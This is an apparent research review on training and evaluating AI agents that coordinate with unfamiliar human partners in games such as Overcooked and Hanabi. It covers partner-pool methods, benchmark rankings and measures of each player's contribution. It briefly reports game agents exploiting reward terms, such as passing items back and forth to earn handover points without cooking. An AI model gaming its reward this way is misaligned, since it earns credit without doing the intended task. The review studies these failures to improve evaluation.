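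Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, again found large drops in the original kitchens. Their self-play agents' scores fell from 158 to 32 in Counter Circuit and from 200 to 10 in Forced Coordination. The paper leaves Asymmetric Advantages out of its main table because every method did well there. Gessler's agents, trained with a version of the same learning algorithm, had scored 138 with strangers in Forced Coordination, so the size of the drop depends a lot on the details of training.

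Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might do better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, because tricks that suit a single floor plan would no longer be enough. Jha and colleagues tried this in 2025 with computer-generated kitchens, and their self-play agents did work better with people, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). But when Zhang and colleagues trained several such agents, the agents still developed different habits. When holding an onion in the same spot in Counter Circuit, some preferred to walk left and others to go up to the pot. Training with varied partners as well as varied kitchens improved results further, including in a study with 73 people.

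### People have conventions too

A good teammate does have conventions. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured how much people read into each other's actions in Hanabi. For every card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then subtracted the actual failure rate. In human pairs, cards failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. In pairs of rule-based AIs, the difference was −0.6 points, since most of their plays were certain to succeed.

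People played with three AI partners in the same data. Two of these chose hints by reasoning about what the person would take them to mean, and the third, Outer, did not. On the literal information, the cards people played had a similar chance of failing with all three, between 38% and 41%. With one of the first two partners, only 14.4% actually failed. With Outer, 34.4% did. People seem to have gone on trusting hints that had no hidden meaning, so here the human misread the AI. (Two participants made more than half of the plays, but the contrast with Outer also held within participants.)

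Cross-play can show that agents rely on conventions, but not which ones. Fukushima and Puphal used the same measure to find a convention that agents lacked, in which experienced players sometimes hint at one card to say something about another. When the hint was a colour, the resulting plays beat the literal prediction by 61 points for people but only 14 for the agents in the comparison that relied most on conventions. Those agents still scored 24.16 on average, against 18.52 for the human games. The people came from an online community that teaches a shared system of conventions, so casual players would probably rely on conventions less.

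Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about how people communicate, but this doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had them play a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. With no agreed code, she should let Bob see it, which guarantees a net gain of 5 points. But Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, turned the light on for a cat, and GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean a dog. Each model justified its own code as the natural one.

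More capable models did not consistently do better. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol paid to show the animal far less often than GPT-5.2 did. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to choose the safe option consistently, but also made them too cautious in games where partners could have worked out a convention as they played.

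## Training with many kinds of partner

An agent can prepare to play with strangers by practising with unfamiliar partners. Carroll and colleagues used models that imitate real players, but this approach requires recordings of human games, and a model trained on only a handful of games captures little of how people play. Most later researchers instead train a pool of artificial partners that behave differently from one another, then train one more agent to do well with all of them. They hope that a real person will resemble one of the partners in the pool.

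### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed the method that most later work starts from, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). For each Overcooked kitchen, it works like this:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. They start from different random seeds, so they can settle on different habits.
2. Save three versions of each agent: the untrained network, the version that reaches half of the final score, and the finished one. This gives 96 partners, from hopeless to expert, at no extra training cost.
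3. Freeze all 96 and train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the pool. Only the new agent learns.

The new agent's policy $\pi$ is a best response to the pool, meaning the policy that scores highest on average alongside those partners:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J(\pi,\pi_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is one of the $K$ partners and $J$ is the team's average score. The agent isn't told which partner it has, but it can infer this from its network's memory of the game so far.

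The lever game shows why this helps. Suppose the pool holds nine partners, each of which always pulls a different 1.0 lever. In a single round the new agent can only guess, and it earns 0.11 on average. Over 20 rounds, if it can see what its partner pulled, it can guess once and then copy, which earns about 0.96 per round. Training with the pool therefore rewards fitting in with a partner's habit, whereas self-play rewards having one. (Copying works here because the partners never budge. If two players copy each other's last lever, a 3 and a 7 become a 7 and a 3, and they keep missing each other. People adapt too, so a human partner is a harder case than a frozen one.)

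Strouse and colleagues also checked which kind of variety mattered. They counted soups delivered per game with test partners that the agents had never met:

| Test partner | Pool with all three versions | Finished versions only | Finished versions with varied network designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of a person | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

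Varying only the training partners' random seeds helped much less than varying their skill. In Overcooked, a clumsy partner leaves onions and plates in odd places, so some of the benefit of Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) may come from practice in unfamiliar positions, as in Gessler and colleagues' experiment, and have little to do with conventions.

In the human study, 114 people recruited online each played with every type of agent in random order. After every two games, they reported which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. They scored significantly higher with the FCP agent than with agents trained by self-play, agents trained together in a population, or agents trained with an imitation of human play, and they preferred it to all three.

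The varied pool's win over imitation is less impressive because the imitator learned from so little human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of that data to train the imitator that served as a practice partner. The result leaves open how the pool would compare with an imitator trained on much more data.

### Other ways to fill the pool

FCP leaves its variety of habits to luck, since nothing stops 32 training runs from ending up in much the same place. Maximum Entropy Population-based training, or MEP, pays the partners to be different. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, borrow the idea and write the bonus for taking action $a$ after observing $o$ essentially as

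$$-\log\bar\pi(a\mid o)$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average policy of the pool. An action that the pool takes 90% of the time in that situation earns a bonus of about 0.1, and one that it takes 5% of the time earns about 3.0.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) introduces CoMeDi, a method that trains each new partner to score well with a copy of itself and badly with the partners already in the pool, so that it has to find a different convention. A partner could cheat by recognising an unfamiliar partner and then refusing to cooperate. CoMeDi discourages this by also training agents to keep playing sensibly from positions reached by mismatched partners.

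In the CoMeDi study's Overcooked games with real people, teams averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, and only the CoMeDi agent beat that, by a barely statistically significant margin (p = 0.045). The games also gave some support to the idea that people follow several conventions, because the one that ordinary self-play finds suited them in only half of the situations where the conventions differed.

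People also differ in what they like doing. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, the agent trains with partners whose rewards it can't see. Each partner's reward is a weighted sum of events in the kitchen, with the weights drawn at random. In one set of kitchens with several recipes, picking up an onion could be worth −5, 0 or 5 points to the partner, picking up a tomato 0, 10 or 20, and delivering a soup −10 or 0. The weight on the actual score was either 1 or 0, so some partners gained nothing from scoring. With 11 such weights, there are 23,328 possible combinations. Many are absurd, but they include partners that avoid onions and partners that never deliver soup.

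All these pools contain a fixed number of partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a model that can produce new ones. In its method, GAMMA, one network compresses each recorded game into a short list of numbers, $z$, that represents the partner's style. A second network learns to predict the partner's next action from $z$ and the game so far. To create a partner, the program draws a new $z$ and lets the second network play, which can also produce styles between the recorded ones.

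A generative model also helps when human data is scarce. Liang and colleagues first train it on games between artificial agents, which they can generate in any number, and then fine-tune it on a small set of human games.

### Different strategies or just different movements

Partners can move differently but follow the same strategy. For example, two cooks may take different routes around a kitchen while both only carry onions. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the members of several pools behave in the same situation, on a scale where 0 means identically. MEP pools averaged 0.336, slightly above FCP's 0.309. But in Forced Coordination, the two most similar partners in the MEP pool were nearly identical, differing by only 0.005.

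In *POPGEN* (October 2026), Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues reported a failure of this kind. In their version of Overcooked, the self-play partners that FCP draws on were mostly onion carriers. An agent trained with them rarely had to fetch an onion, and it put none in the pot when it played with new partners.

POPGEN creates training partners from written descriptions. A language model proposes many styles of play, such as a cook who specialises in getting onions to the pot, then picks the most realistic and specific ones and writes each as a short program. A second model checks whether the program plays as described, and the first revises the code until it does or a limit on attempts is reached. An agent then trains with the finished programs, playing more often with the partners it does badly with. This last step, which MEP also uses, guards against an agent that has a high average score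 but fails with some partners. For example, an agent that delivers ten soups with each of nine partners and none with a tenth averages nine, which is higher than the average of an agent that delivers eight with everyone.

The resulting agent took on whatever job its partner left. Across four test partners, 26% of the subtasks it completed were bringing onions, 26% starting the pot, 27% scooping soup and 21% serving. Teiletche and colleagues also looked at each agent's score with its worst test partner, which in Overcooked averaged 31.2 points for POPGEN, 11.2 for CoMeDi and zero for FCP. POPGEN's score varied a lot between training runs (standard deviation 44.6), so some runs did much worse than the average.

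Training for Overcooked doesn't seem to require many partner styles. With only one or two in the pool, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. Worst-case scores improved sharply from three styles onwards, and average scores levelled off after four. The test partners were all hand-written scripts, not people. Their distinct roles are the sort of variety POPGEN is designed to produce, so results with people could be less favourable.

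Kang and colleagues vary the practice partners by penalising each one for getting close to a chosen state of the game, such as a cook standing in a particular spot. The partner then has to find another way to make soup, and different penalised states lead to different ways of making it. The agent being trained plays the ordinary game without knowing which state is penalised, half the time with these partners and half the time with copies of itself. The agent learns little from a partner that can't pick up plates, so the program gradually stops choosing states that cooks can't do without.

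They also tested the method on a small puzzle in which four agents must each go to a different one of four destinations. There are 24 ways to assign them, all equally good. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs. FCP raised the score with agents from other runs to 236, and state blocking raised it to 957.

Forty people then played one-minute games in the five standard kitchens. They scored highest with the state-blocking agent in every kitchen. They also bumped into it less often per soup delivered than into any other agent, and rated it the smoothest to work with.

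### Many kitchens as well as many partners

Jha and colleagues had varied the kitchens and kept self-play. If $m$ is a kitchen drawn from their generator $\mathcal{M}$, the agent learns the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M}}\left[J(\pi,\pi;m)\right]$$

Agents trained in many versions of a game can still develop private habits, because their training partner is still a copy of themselves. Zhang and colleagues saw this in a simple foraging game where two players score only when they stand on the same one of two goals. Agents trained this way coped well when the goals moved, but did worse with an unfamiliar partner. FCP agents failed when the goals moved.

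In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained six partners by self-play across generated kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions of each, and trained a new agent with all 18 while the kitchens kept changing. Jha and colleagues had tried something similar and got poor results. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues also trained the agent to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's next move.

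In the foraging game with both new goals and new partners, their agent scored about twice as much as one that had trained only with copies of itself. In their Overcooked study, 73 people each played a short game with each of six agents in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. They scored significantly higher with the new agent than with any of the other five, which included FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and Jha's method. They also found it more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in their way. The FCP, MEP and CoMeDi agents had trained in the kitchen used for the test, which the new agent had never seen.

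This agent also adjusts to its partner's skill. In one position in Coordination Ring, it is carrying an onion, the top pot already has two, and the nearer pot on the right has one. With a well-trained partner, it tends to use the nearer pot, apparently relying on the partner to bring the next onion. With a poorly trained one, it tends to walk to the top pot and complete that soup itself. Its internal estimates of human partners' skill loosely matched how much Overcooked experience those partners reported.

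Zhang and colleagues' pool of training partners was less varied than CoMeDi's by their own measure (0.299 against 0.429), but their agent did better with people. So a more varied pool doesn't automatically produce a better teammate.

### Recognising a partner and steering the team

Part of the explanation may be that a varied pool is hard to learn from. Adapting to each partner takes memory and several strategies, and an agent can often get a decent average score with one generic strategy that works tolerably with everyone. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, demonstrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it with one of four letters. Bob guesses the number and is then told the answer. Different Alices use different codes, but Bob has 16 rounds to learn the code. With few Alices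 in training, a single best response learned the codes about as well as the alternative that Ni and colleagues propose, but it fell behind as they added more.

One alternative to training a single best response to the whole pool of partners is to sort the pool into groups that play well together and train a specialist for each group. During a game, a set of networks predicts what the partner intends to do, such as fetch an onion, and the agent switches to the specialist for the group whose behaviour fits best. In Overcooked tests that used only simulated partners, this method matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens.

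Recognition gets harder when the partner is out of sight. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, used a cooking game about burritos in which each player sees only the seven-by-seven block of squares around them. Their agent trains with partners from a generative model, as in GAMMA, and also learns to estimate where its hidden partner is and what that partner will do next. With unfamiliar test partners, it scored 125.8 in a ring-shaped kitchen, compared with 77.3 for the best rival. In a kitchen that forces the players to cooperate, it was only slightly ahead (25.4 against 24.0). Sixty-six people each played with this agent and two others that used generative models, including GAMMA. They scored highest with this agent and most often ranked it the easiest to cooperate with.

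Sheng and Paleja go further and train the agent to push the team towards better habits. They first reward the practice partners for influence. If a teammate had a 30% chance of making a useful follow-up move within the next few steps, and an agent's action raises that to 80%, the agent earns 0.5 points. (Rewarding handovers directly worked badly, because agents learned to pass things back and forth without cooking anything.) A separate network then learns to tell which team in the pool a game in progress looks like. If $p_t(m)$ is the resemblance to team $m$ at step $t$, and $S(m)$ is how well that team scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the current game is

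$$Q_t=\sum_m p_t(m)\,S(m)$$

The agent earns a bonus when $Q$ rises. Suppose two teams have scores of 0.9 and 0.4. If a game shifts from looking 30% like the better team to 60%, $Q$ rises from 0.55 to 0.70 and the bonus is 0.15 times a constant.

Sheng and Paleja compared their agent with MEP and GAMMA in a small test with thirty people. Ten played alone with an agent, and the other twenty formed ten pairs that each played with one. Each team size played in three kitchens, and Sheng and Paleja's agent did significantly better than both others in one of the three. With one human in a long assembly line, it scored 251.4 to MEP's 217.0 and GAMMA's 173.7. With two humans in Forced Coordination, it scored 479.1 to MEP's 435.1 and GAMMA's 423.0. The differences in the other four settings were not significant, and participants trusted the machine teammates less than the human ones.

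Unlike an agent that only tolerates different ways of playing, an agent that steers its partner pushes them towards whatever scored well among artificial teams, and a person may not want to play that way. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that the pool may not contain the kinds of cooperation people prefer.

### Partners from outside the pool

In ordinary cross-play, the test partners come from the same training method as the agent, or a similar one. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, tested agents with partners that were produced differently. They split the controls of a spacecraft-landing game so that the agent fires the main engine, its partner fires the side thrusters, and neither can land the craft alone.

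Their practice partners have some of the physical limits of people. Between 140 and 190 milliseconds usually pass before such a partner's decision takes effect. It then needs a pause before its next action, and it doesn't notice small changes in speed or tilt. Each partner gets slightly different limits. The researchers trained agents with these partners, with FCP partners, and with a population whose members learned by playing one another, using pools of 45 or so in each case. They then tested every agent with new partners of each kind, plus some from pairs that had learned together:

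| Training partners | Score with new partners of the same kind | Score with partners of other kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-like limits | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| Population | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| FCP | 280.1 | 232.6 |

The FCP agents lost 47.6 points when the partners came from an unfamiliar source, and the population agents lost 34.9. The agents that had trained with the limited partners gained 63.1, mostly because limited partners are the hardest for anyone to play with. When Simmons and colleagues compared agents only on partners from sources that neither had trained with, the three methods scored about the same. So far, training with partners that have human-like limits has made agents depend less on where their partners come from, but it hasn't made them better teammates.

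It is unknown whether this approach would work better with people, and a study in which 100 people will play alongside the agents is still only planned. In a pilot, 20 people played the game alone, and the limited partners played more like them than ordinary agents did. The limited partners were 4.12 from the humans on a measure of difference in play, compared with 7.41 for the ordinary agents and typically 1.19 between two random halves of the human group. The limited partners pressed the side thrusters for almost exactly as long as people did, but matched people less closely in how often they did nothing.

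All these methods share a weakness, because a person is always an unfamiliar kind of partner. Varied artificial partners help only if some of them happen to play like people. Human proxies, which are models trained to imitate people, are an imperfect check because their range of play is also narrow. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* plots games by proxies next to games by the people they imitate in three of the standard kitchens, and the proxies don't cover the full human range. An agent could do well with every proxy and still fail with a player whose style the proxies missed.

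The ranking of the older methods also changes from one paper to the next. In Forced Coordination, Kang and colleagues measured an average cross-play score of 140 for FCP and 43 for MEP, but MEP did slightly better than FCP with the worst partners in Teiletche and colleagues' Overcooked test. GAMMA was introduced as a more sophisticated successor to both, but Sheng and Paleja's participants scored lower with it than with MEP on the assembly line. Their version of GAMMA had learned from MEP partners and used no human data. The newest method usually wins in the paper that introduces it, where its inventors run the human study, choose the kitchens and know their own method best. Kang and colleagues, for instance, tuned theirs separately for each environment. The 2026 results with people are encouraging, but it is too early to rank the methods by them.

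### The Hanabi coordination challenge

Shared test partners would make such comparisons fairer. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) provides some for Hanabi. The researchers used 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live to build four human proxies, two for each team size.

Each proxy began as an imitator of the recorded players. Imitators tend to go wrong in positions that the recorded games never reached, so the researchers then let the proxies practise by self-play. To keep them from inventing private conventions, they added a penalty for drifting away from the imitator. The proxy minimises

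$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{imitator}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{proxy}})$$

The first term falls as the proxy learns to score more points, and the second measures how far its move probabilities are from the imitator's. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, balances them. Dizdarević and colleagues checked that the finished proxies still played well with the original imitators, predicted human moves and gave hints at about the rate people do.

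Developers can't download the proxies, because they could then train an agent to suit those particular partners. They get 3,079 of the human games to learn from. When an agent is ready, they register the experiment before it plays 1,000 games with the proxies over the internet. Its average and median scores go on a public leaderboard. An optional second task is to predict human moves in games that nobody outside the project has seen. Keeping most of the human data private also favours methods that can learn from a small amount, which is all that most games have.

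The researchers tested several existing approaches, including a best response to an imitator, an agent built on the language model DeepSeek-R1, and FCP, which had not been tested in Hanabi before. They concluded that current methods have significant difficulty playing in a way that suits people.

All the recorded games follow the H-group conventions, a collection of techniques that players on hanab.live learn and combine. The published two-player games average 23.37 points out of 25. A top score on the leaderboard would show that an agent can play well with people who use these conventions, but not whether it can play well with a family trying Hanabi for the first time.

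*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), an earlier study, suggests that an agent's results depend a lot on which people it plays with. People of mixed skill played Hanabi with unfamiliar partners, who were either experts with more than 500 hours of practice or one of two AI agents. Random usernames and artificial thinking time hid which kind of partner each person had. Overall, both agents scored higher than the experts. One agent was just a best response to a model that imitated human players, the approach Carroll and colleagues had used in Overcooked. The agents' advantage came mainly from games with less experienced players, although the groups were small. In games with expert players, the human experts scored clearly higher than the agents.

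## How a high team score can hide an AI that does everything

Most research on agents that play with unfamiliar partners ranks them by team score. That score doesn't show how much each player contributed, which matters if the agent's job is to help a person play.

In a hypothetical kitchen, a human working alone delivers 4 soups per game, while agents A and B each deliver 10 alone. When the human plays with agent A, the team delivers 11 soups, of which the human delivers 1. With agent B, the team delivers 9, of which the human delivers 6.

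| Measure | Team A | Team B | Higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team score | 11 | 9 | A |
| Human's marginal value (team score minus the AI's solo score) | 11 − 10 = +1 | 9 − 10 = −1 | A |
| Change in the human's own deliveries | 1 − 4 = −3 | 6 − 4 = +2 | B |
| Human's share of deliveries | 9% | 67% | B |

Agent A is the better teammate by team score and marginal value, but the person playing with A delivers fewer soups than they would alone. Agent B and its partner deliver one soup fewer than B would alone, but the person does much more of the delivering than with A.

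Each measure can mislead. The human's marginal value, for example, depends on how good the AI is alone. If the pots can produce only 11 soups in a game and agent A makes 10 alone, even a highly skilled human can add at most 1.

Each player's share of the work depends on what we count. Delivery is only the last step, so the human in team B may have only delivered soups that the agent cooked. If we counted onions instead, that human's share might be zero. Two cooks can also split the work evenly while ignoring each other. Biswas and colleagues list earlier studies that counted each cook's productive actions or completed tasks, and object that such counts don't show whether the partners' work was connected.

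Measuring human gain requires choosing a goal and a baseline. The −3 and +2 in the table assume that the person wants to deliver soups themselves and that the baseline is playing alone. If they only want the team to do well, the gain is 11 − 4 = +7 with A and 9 − 4 = +5 with B, so A is ahead again.

Which agent is better depends on how much the player values delivering soups themselves, so more data about the kitchen wouldn't settle it. Suppose each soup is worth 1 to the player, plus a bonus of $w$ if they deliver it. Team A is then worth $11+w$ and team B $9+6w$, so B is better when $w$ is above 0.4. A player trying to climb a ranked ladder may put $w$ near zero, while one who plays to enjoy cooking may put it much higher. Choosing $w$ is a value judgement, and a developer who evaluates agents only by team score has set it to zero.

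### Interdependence

Biswas and colleagues propose counting how often one partner's work makes the other's possible. They describe each action by the facts that must hold before it and the facts it makes true. For example, a cook can pick up an onion from a counter only if there is one there, and putting an onion down makes that so. An action $a_j$ by one player and a later action $a_i$ by the other are interdependent if

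$$\text{add}(a_j^{t})\subseteq\text{pre}(a_i^{t+k})$$

where $\text{add}$ is the set of facts that the earlier action makes true and $\text{pre}$ is the set that the later action needs.

They call an interdependence constructive if the object ends up in a delivered soup and the players aren't just passing it back and forth. The second condition rules out the trick Sheng and Paleja saw agents learn when handovers earned points.

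This is a narrow definition of cooperation. Two cooks who sensibly take one pot each and keep out of each other's way may have no interdependence. A low count also doesn't show whether the AI did everything, the human did, or they worked separately.

Biswas and colleagues tested four kinds of agent that train with a pool of partners: FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE. HSP, from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, trains with partners that have hidden preferences, and COLE keeps changing its pool during training. The tests used two layouts, Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone, and Counter Circuit, where either can.

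They recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 for the main study. Most had never played *Overcooked*. Each participant played 16 rounds with different AI partners. The averages were:

| Agent | Forced Coordination: score | Forced Coordination: constructive interdependencies | Counter Circuit: score | Counter Circuit: constructive interdependencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COLE | 56.9 | 11.4 | 76.2 | 1.9 |
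| MEP | 44.1 | 8.7 | 50.0 | 0.9 |
| HSP | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41.1 | 1.4 |
| FCP | 35.3 | 7.1 | 22.6 | 1.0 |

In Forced Coordination, score and interdependence rose together (a correlation of 0.81). This is almost inevitable, because every soup needs something from the other cook. In Counter Circuit, the correlation was only 0.19. COLE's teams scored 76 points there, or nearly four soups at the usual 20 points each. Those soups need about eleven onions, plus dishes, but the partners averaged fewer than two useful handovers.

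The contrast was sharper when agents played with copies of themselves. In Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies and HSP averaged 1.8.

The researchers also paired the agents with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the middle counter for its partner to use. HSP and FCP ignored all of these onions and scored nothing. COLE ignored 89% of them but still scored 36 points, and MEP ignored 76% but scored 43. The scripted cook never finished a soup itself, so it couldn't hide HSP and FCP's failure by scoring for them. An agent's failures are easier to see with a partner like this than with one that can do the whole job.

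When paired with real people in Counter Circuit, the agents failed to take up between 70% (COLE) and 98% (FCP) of the interactions that people started. These figures probably overstate how often the agents missed a real attempt to cooperate, because the analysis treats putting a usable object on a counter as a possible start to cooperation, and a person may put down an onion just to free their hands.

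In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added constructive interdependence to the training reward of FCP, MEP and HSP. The agents learned to make more useful handovers, and their scores stayed about the same. The evidence consists of training curves, so it's unclear whether people would enjoy playing with these agents more.

### Asking the player

Questionnaires can measure things that a game log doesn't record, such as whether a person felt ignored. After each round, Biswas and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had responded to their attempts to work with it. The average answer for Counter Circuit was 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly but significantly above neutral, even though the agents had ignored most of what people put down.

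Biswas and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on players' impressions. They may be right, but players may also have counted responses that the measure leaves out, such as an agent stepping aside to let them pass. The players' ratings did follow the agents' behaviour to some extent, since they rated partners as more responsive in Forced Coordination, where the agents ignored only about 40% of attempts.

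Part of the trouble is that a short question can mean several things. Kang and colleagues, for example, had players rate the statement "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team" from 1 to 7. A high rating might mean that the agent adapted to the player, or just that the team delivered a lot of soup.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* introduces two longer questionnaires, both answered on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner's behaviour in one joint task, such as whether it made its aims clear, was predictable and dependable, and took account of what the person told it. The researchers based the statements on an existing list of eight qualities of a good partner in joint activity.

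The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements in three groups. The team group includes "The agent and I were a team", the self group includes "I contributed to achieving the common goal", and the partner group includes "The agent supported me". Both scales have a version for human partners, so researchers can compare an AI with a person on the same questions.

To validate the scales, the researchers used three studies with 409 people in total. In one, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners. These were another person, an agent with rules based on human play, and a reinforcement learning agent that had trained with the rule-based one. The researchers expected ratings to fall in that order, and mostly they did:

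| Average rating | Person | Rule-based agent | Reinforcement learning agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived Cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming Perception: team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Teaming Perception: partner | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Teaming Perception: self | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Participants learned whether their partner was human after playing but before rating it. Knowing this may have contributed to the human's small lead, but it can't explain the much larger gap between the two agents.

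The self ratings hardly changed. Unfortunately, they are the only ratings of the player's own contribution, and so the most obvious place to look for signs of an AI that dominates. People's answers to the three self statements also didn't agree closely with one another. Internal consistency, which measures this agreement, averaged 0.55 across the studies, compared with 0.93 for the Perceived Cooperativity Scale (the maximum is 1).

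The researchers suggest that people tend to think well of their own efforts whoever they play with. They also note that Hanabi makes both players cooperate, which leaves little room for contributions to vary. The statements about the self were more consistent in the second study, where people had more choice about how involved to be. In that study, 182 people corrected errors in encyclopedia articles with four versions of a chatbot, one of which did not help with the task.

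In the third study, 133 drivers rated Tesla's trip planner using only the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, because a trip planner is not much like a teammate.

These studies are good evidence that the scales distinguish a confusing partner from a sensible one, but much weaker evidence that they would detect a competent partner that takes over. The researchers haven't yet checked the ratings against objective measures of performance, and Hanabi, the only game they used, doesn't let one player do everything. The person in team A, who delivered one of the 11 soups, could truthfully agree that they contributed to the common goal.

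### Human proxies and rankings

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often test agents with human proxies. In Overcooked, the usual proxies don't behave like people. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that these proxies stay in one place most of the time.

A partner that stands still leaves nearly all the work to the agent and, if it's out of the way, doesn't compete for the pots. An agent that does everything should do well in such a test, so testing with proxies may favour the agents that people would find domineering. Biswas and colleagues' results are consistent with this but don't prove it. With a proxy in Counter Circuit, MEP scored 140 with about one constructive interdependence per game, while COLE scored 100 with 7.5. With real people, COLE scored higher than MEP.

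Agents can also learn a proxy's quirks. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* excludes agents trained with a human imitator from its proxy test, because they can easily get a high score that doesn't carry over to play with people.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, checked how much the choice of test partner changes a ranking. They ranked five kinds of agent by their scores with people, then with several kinds of artificial partner. In Counter Circuit, the ranks were:

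| Test partners | HSP | FCP | MEP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with human ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Human proxy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |

A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed. Even 0.60 overstates how well the proxy matches humans, because the self-play agent ranked last with every kind of partner. Without that agent, the correlation falls to 0.2 for the proxy and −0.8 for the self-play partners. The proxy did better in Coordination Ring, where its correlation with the human ranking was 0.90.

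Wang and colleagues also warn about cross-play between agents from different methods. An agent may be paired with partners it trained with, which inflates its score, but if those partners are removed, agents are no longer all tested with the same partners. A cross-play score, like any team score, also doesn't show which partner did the work.

Their own test partners earn extra reward for particular behaviours, such as picking up onions. From a large set of these partners, the program selects ones that call for different responses. It then divides the agent's score with each partner by the score of an agent trained specifically for that partner:

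$$\frac{J(\pi,\pi_w)}{J(\text{BR}(\pi_w),\pi_w)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\pi_w$ the test partner and $\text{BR}(\pi_w)$ the best response to that partner. An agent that scores 60 with a clumsy partner, when 80 was achievable, gets 0.75. If it scores 120 with an expert, when 240 was achievable, it gets 0.5. The ratio keeps expert partners from dominating the average, but it doesn't measure how much of the cooking each player did. The test partners also resemble the ones used to train HSP, which may give HSP an advantage.

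Rankings from real people aren't stable either. In Wang and colleagues' human study, the order in Counter Circuit was HSP, FCP, MEP, COLE. In Biswas and colleagues' study, with the same four methods in the same kitchen, the order was nearly reversed: COLE, MEP, HSP, FCP. The participants were different, and the trained agents may have been too. Still, a proxy that disagrees with one human study isn't necessarily wrong.

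The tests sometimes give the same result. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent that came first with people, in cross-play and with human proxies. The choice of test partner probably matters less when one agent is clearly better than the rest.

*CollabBench* (2026) uses language models to simulate players with different personalities, and filters out those whose reasoning or actions don't fit their description. In a cooking game based on Overcooked, teams with these varied players scored 23% lower than teams in the standard setting. The benchmark also rates agents on helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy. A curt or bossy agent might score poorly on these ratings, but one that does all the cooking could still score well by sending kind and encouraging messages.

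## Rewarding the agent for what the human achieves

A developer who wants an AI teammate to help can change what it is rewarded for. Krishnan, Jyothish and Jia tried the simplest version of this in *Using reinforcement learning to design an AI assistant* (2021), a small student project based on *Space Invaders*. Their assistant earned more reward for shooting aliens far from the player, and more for shooting nearby ones when the player was low on lives. It lost reward whenever the player lost a life.

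The assistant often parked itself at the left edge of the screen and shot aliens as they came past, because nothing in the reward made it chase them. Nearly all the testers thought it improved the game, but most found it more like a competitor than an assistant. This isn't very surprising, since it earned its shooting points for its own kills. (It was also invincible, and one tester disliked that it could win the game alone.)

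Gao and colleagues at the games company Tencent instead rewarded the agent for the human's achievements. They used *Honor of Kings*, a five-a-side battle-arena game similar to *Dota 2*, and started from Wukong, an existing agent trained only to win.

### What players want besides winning

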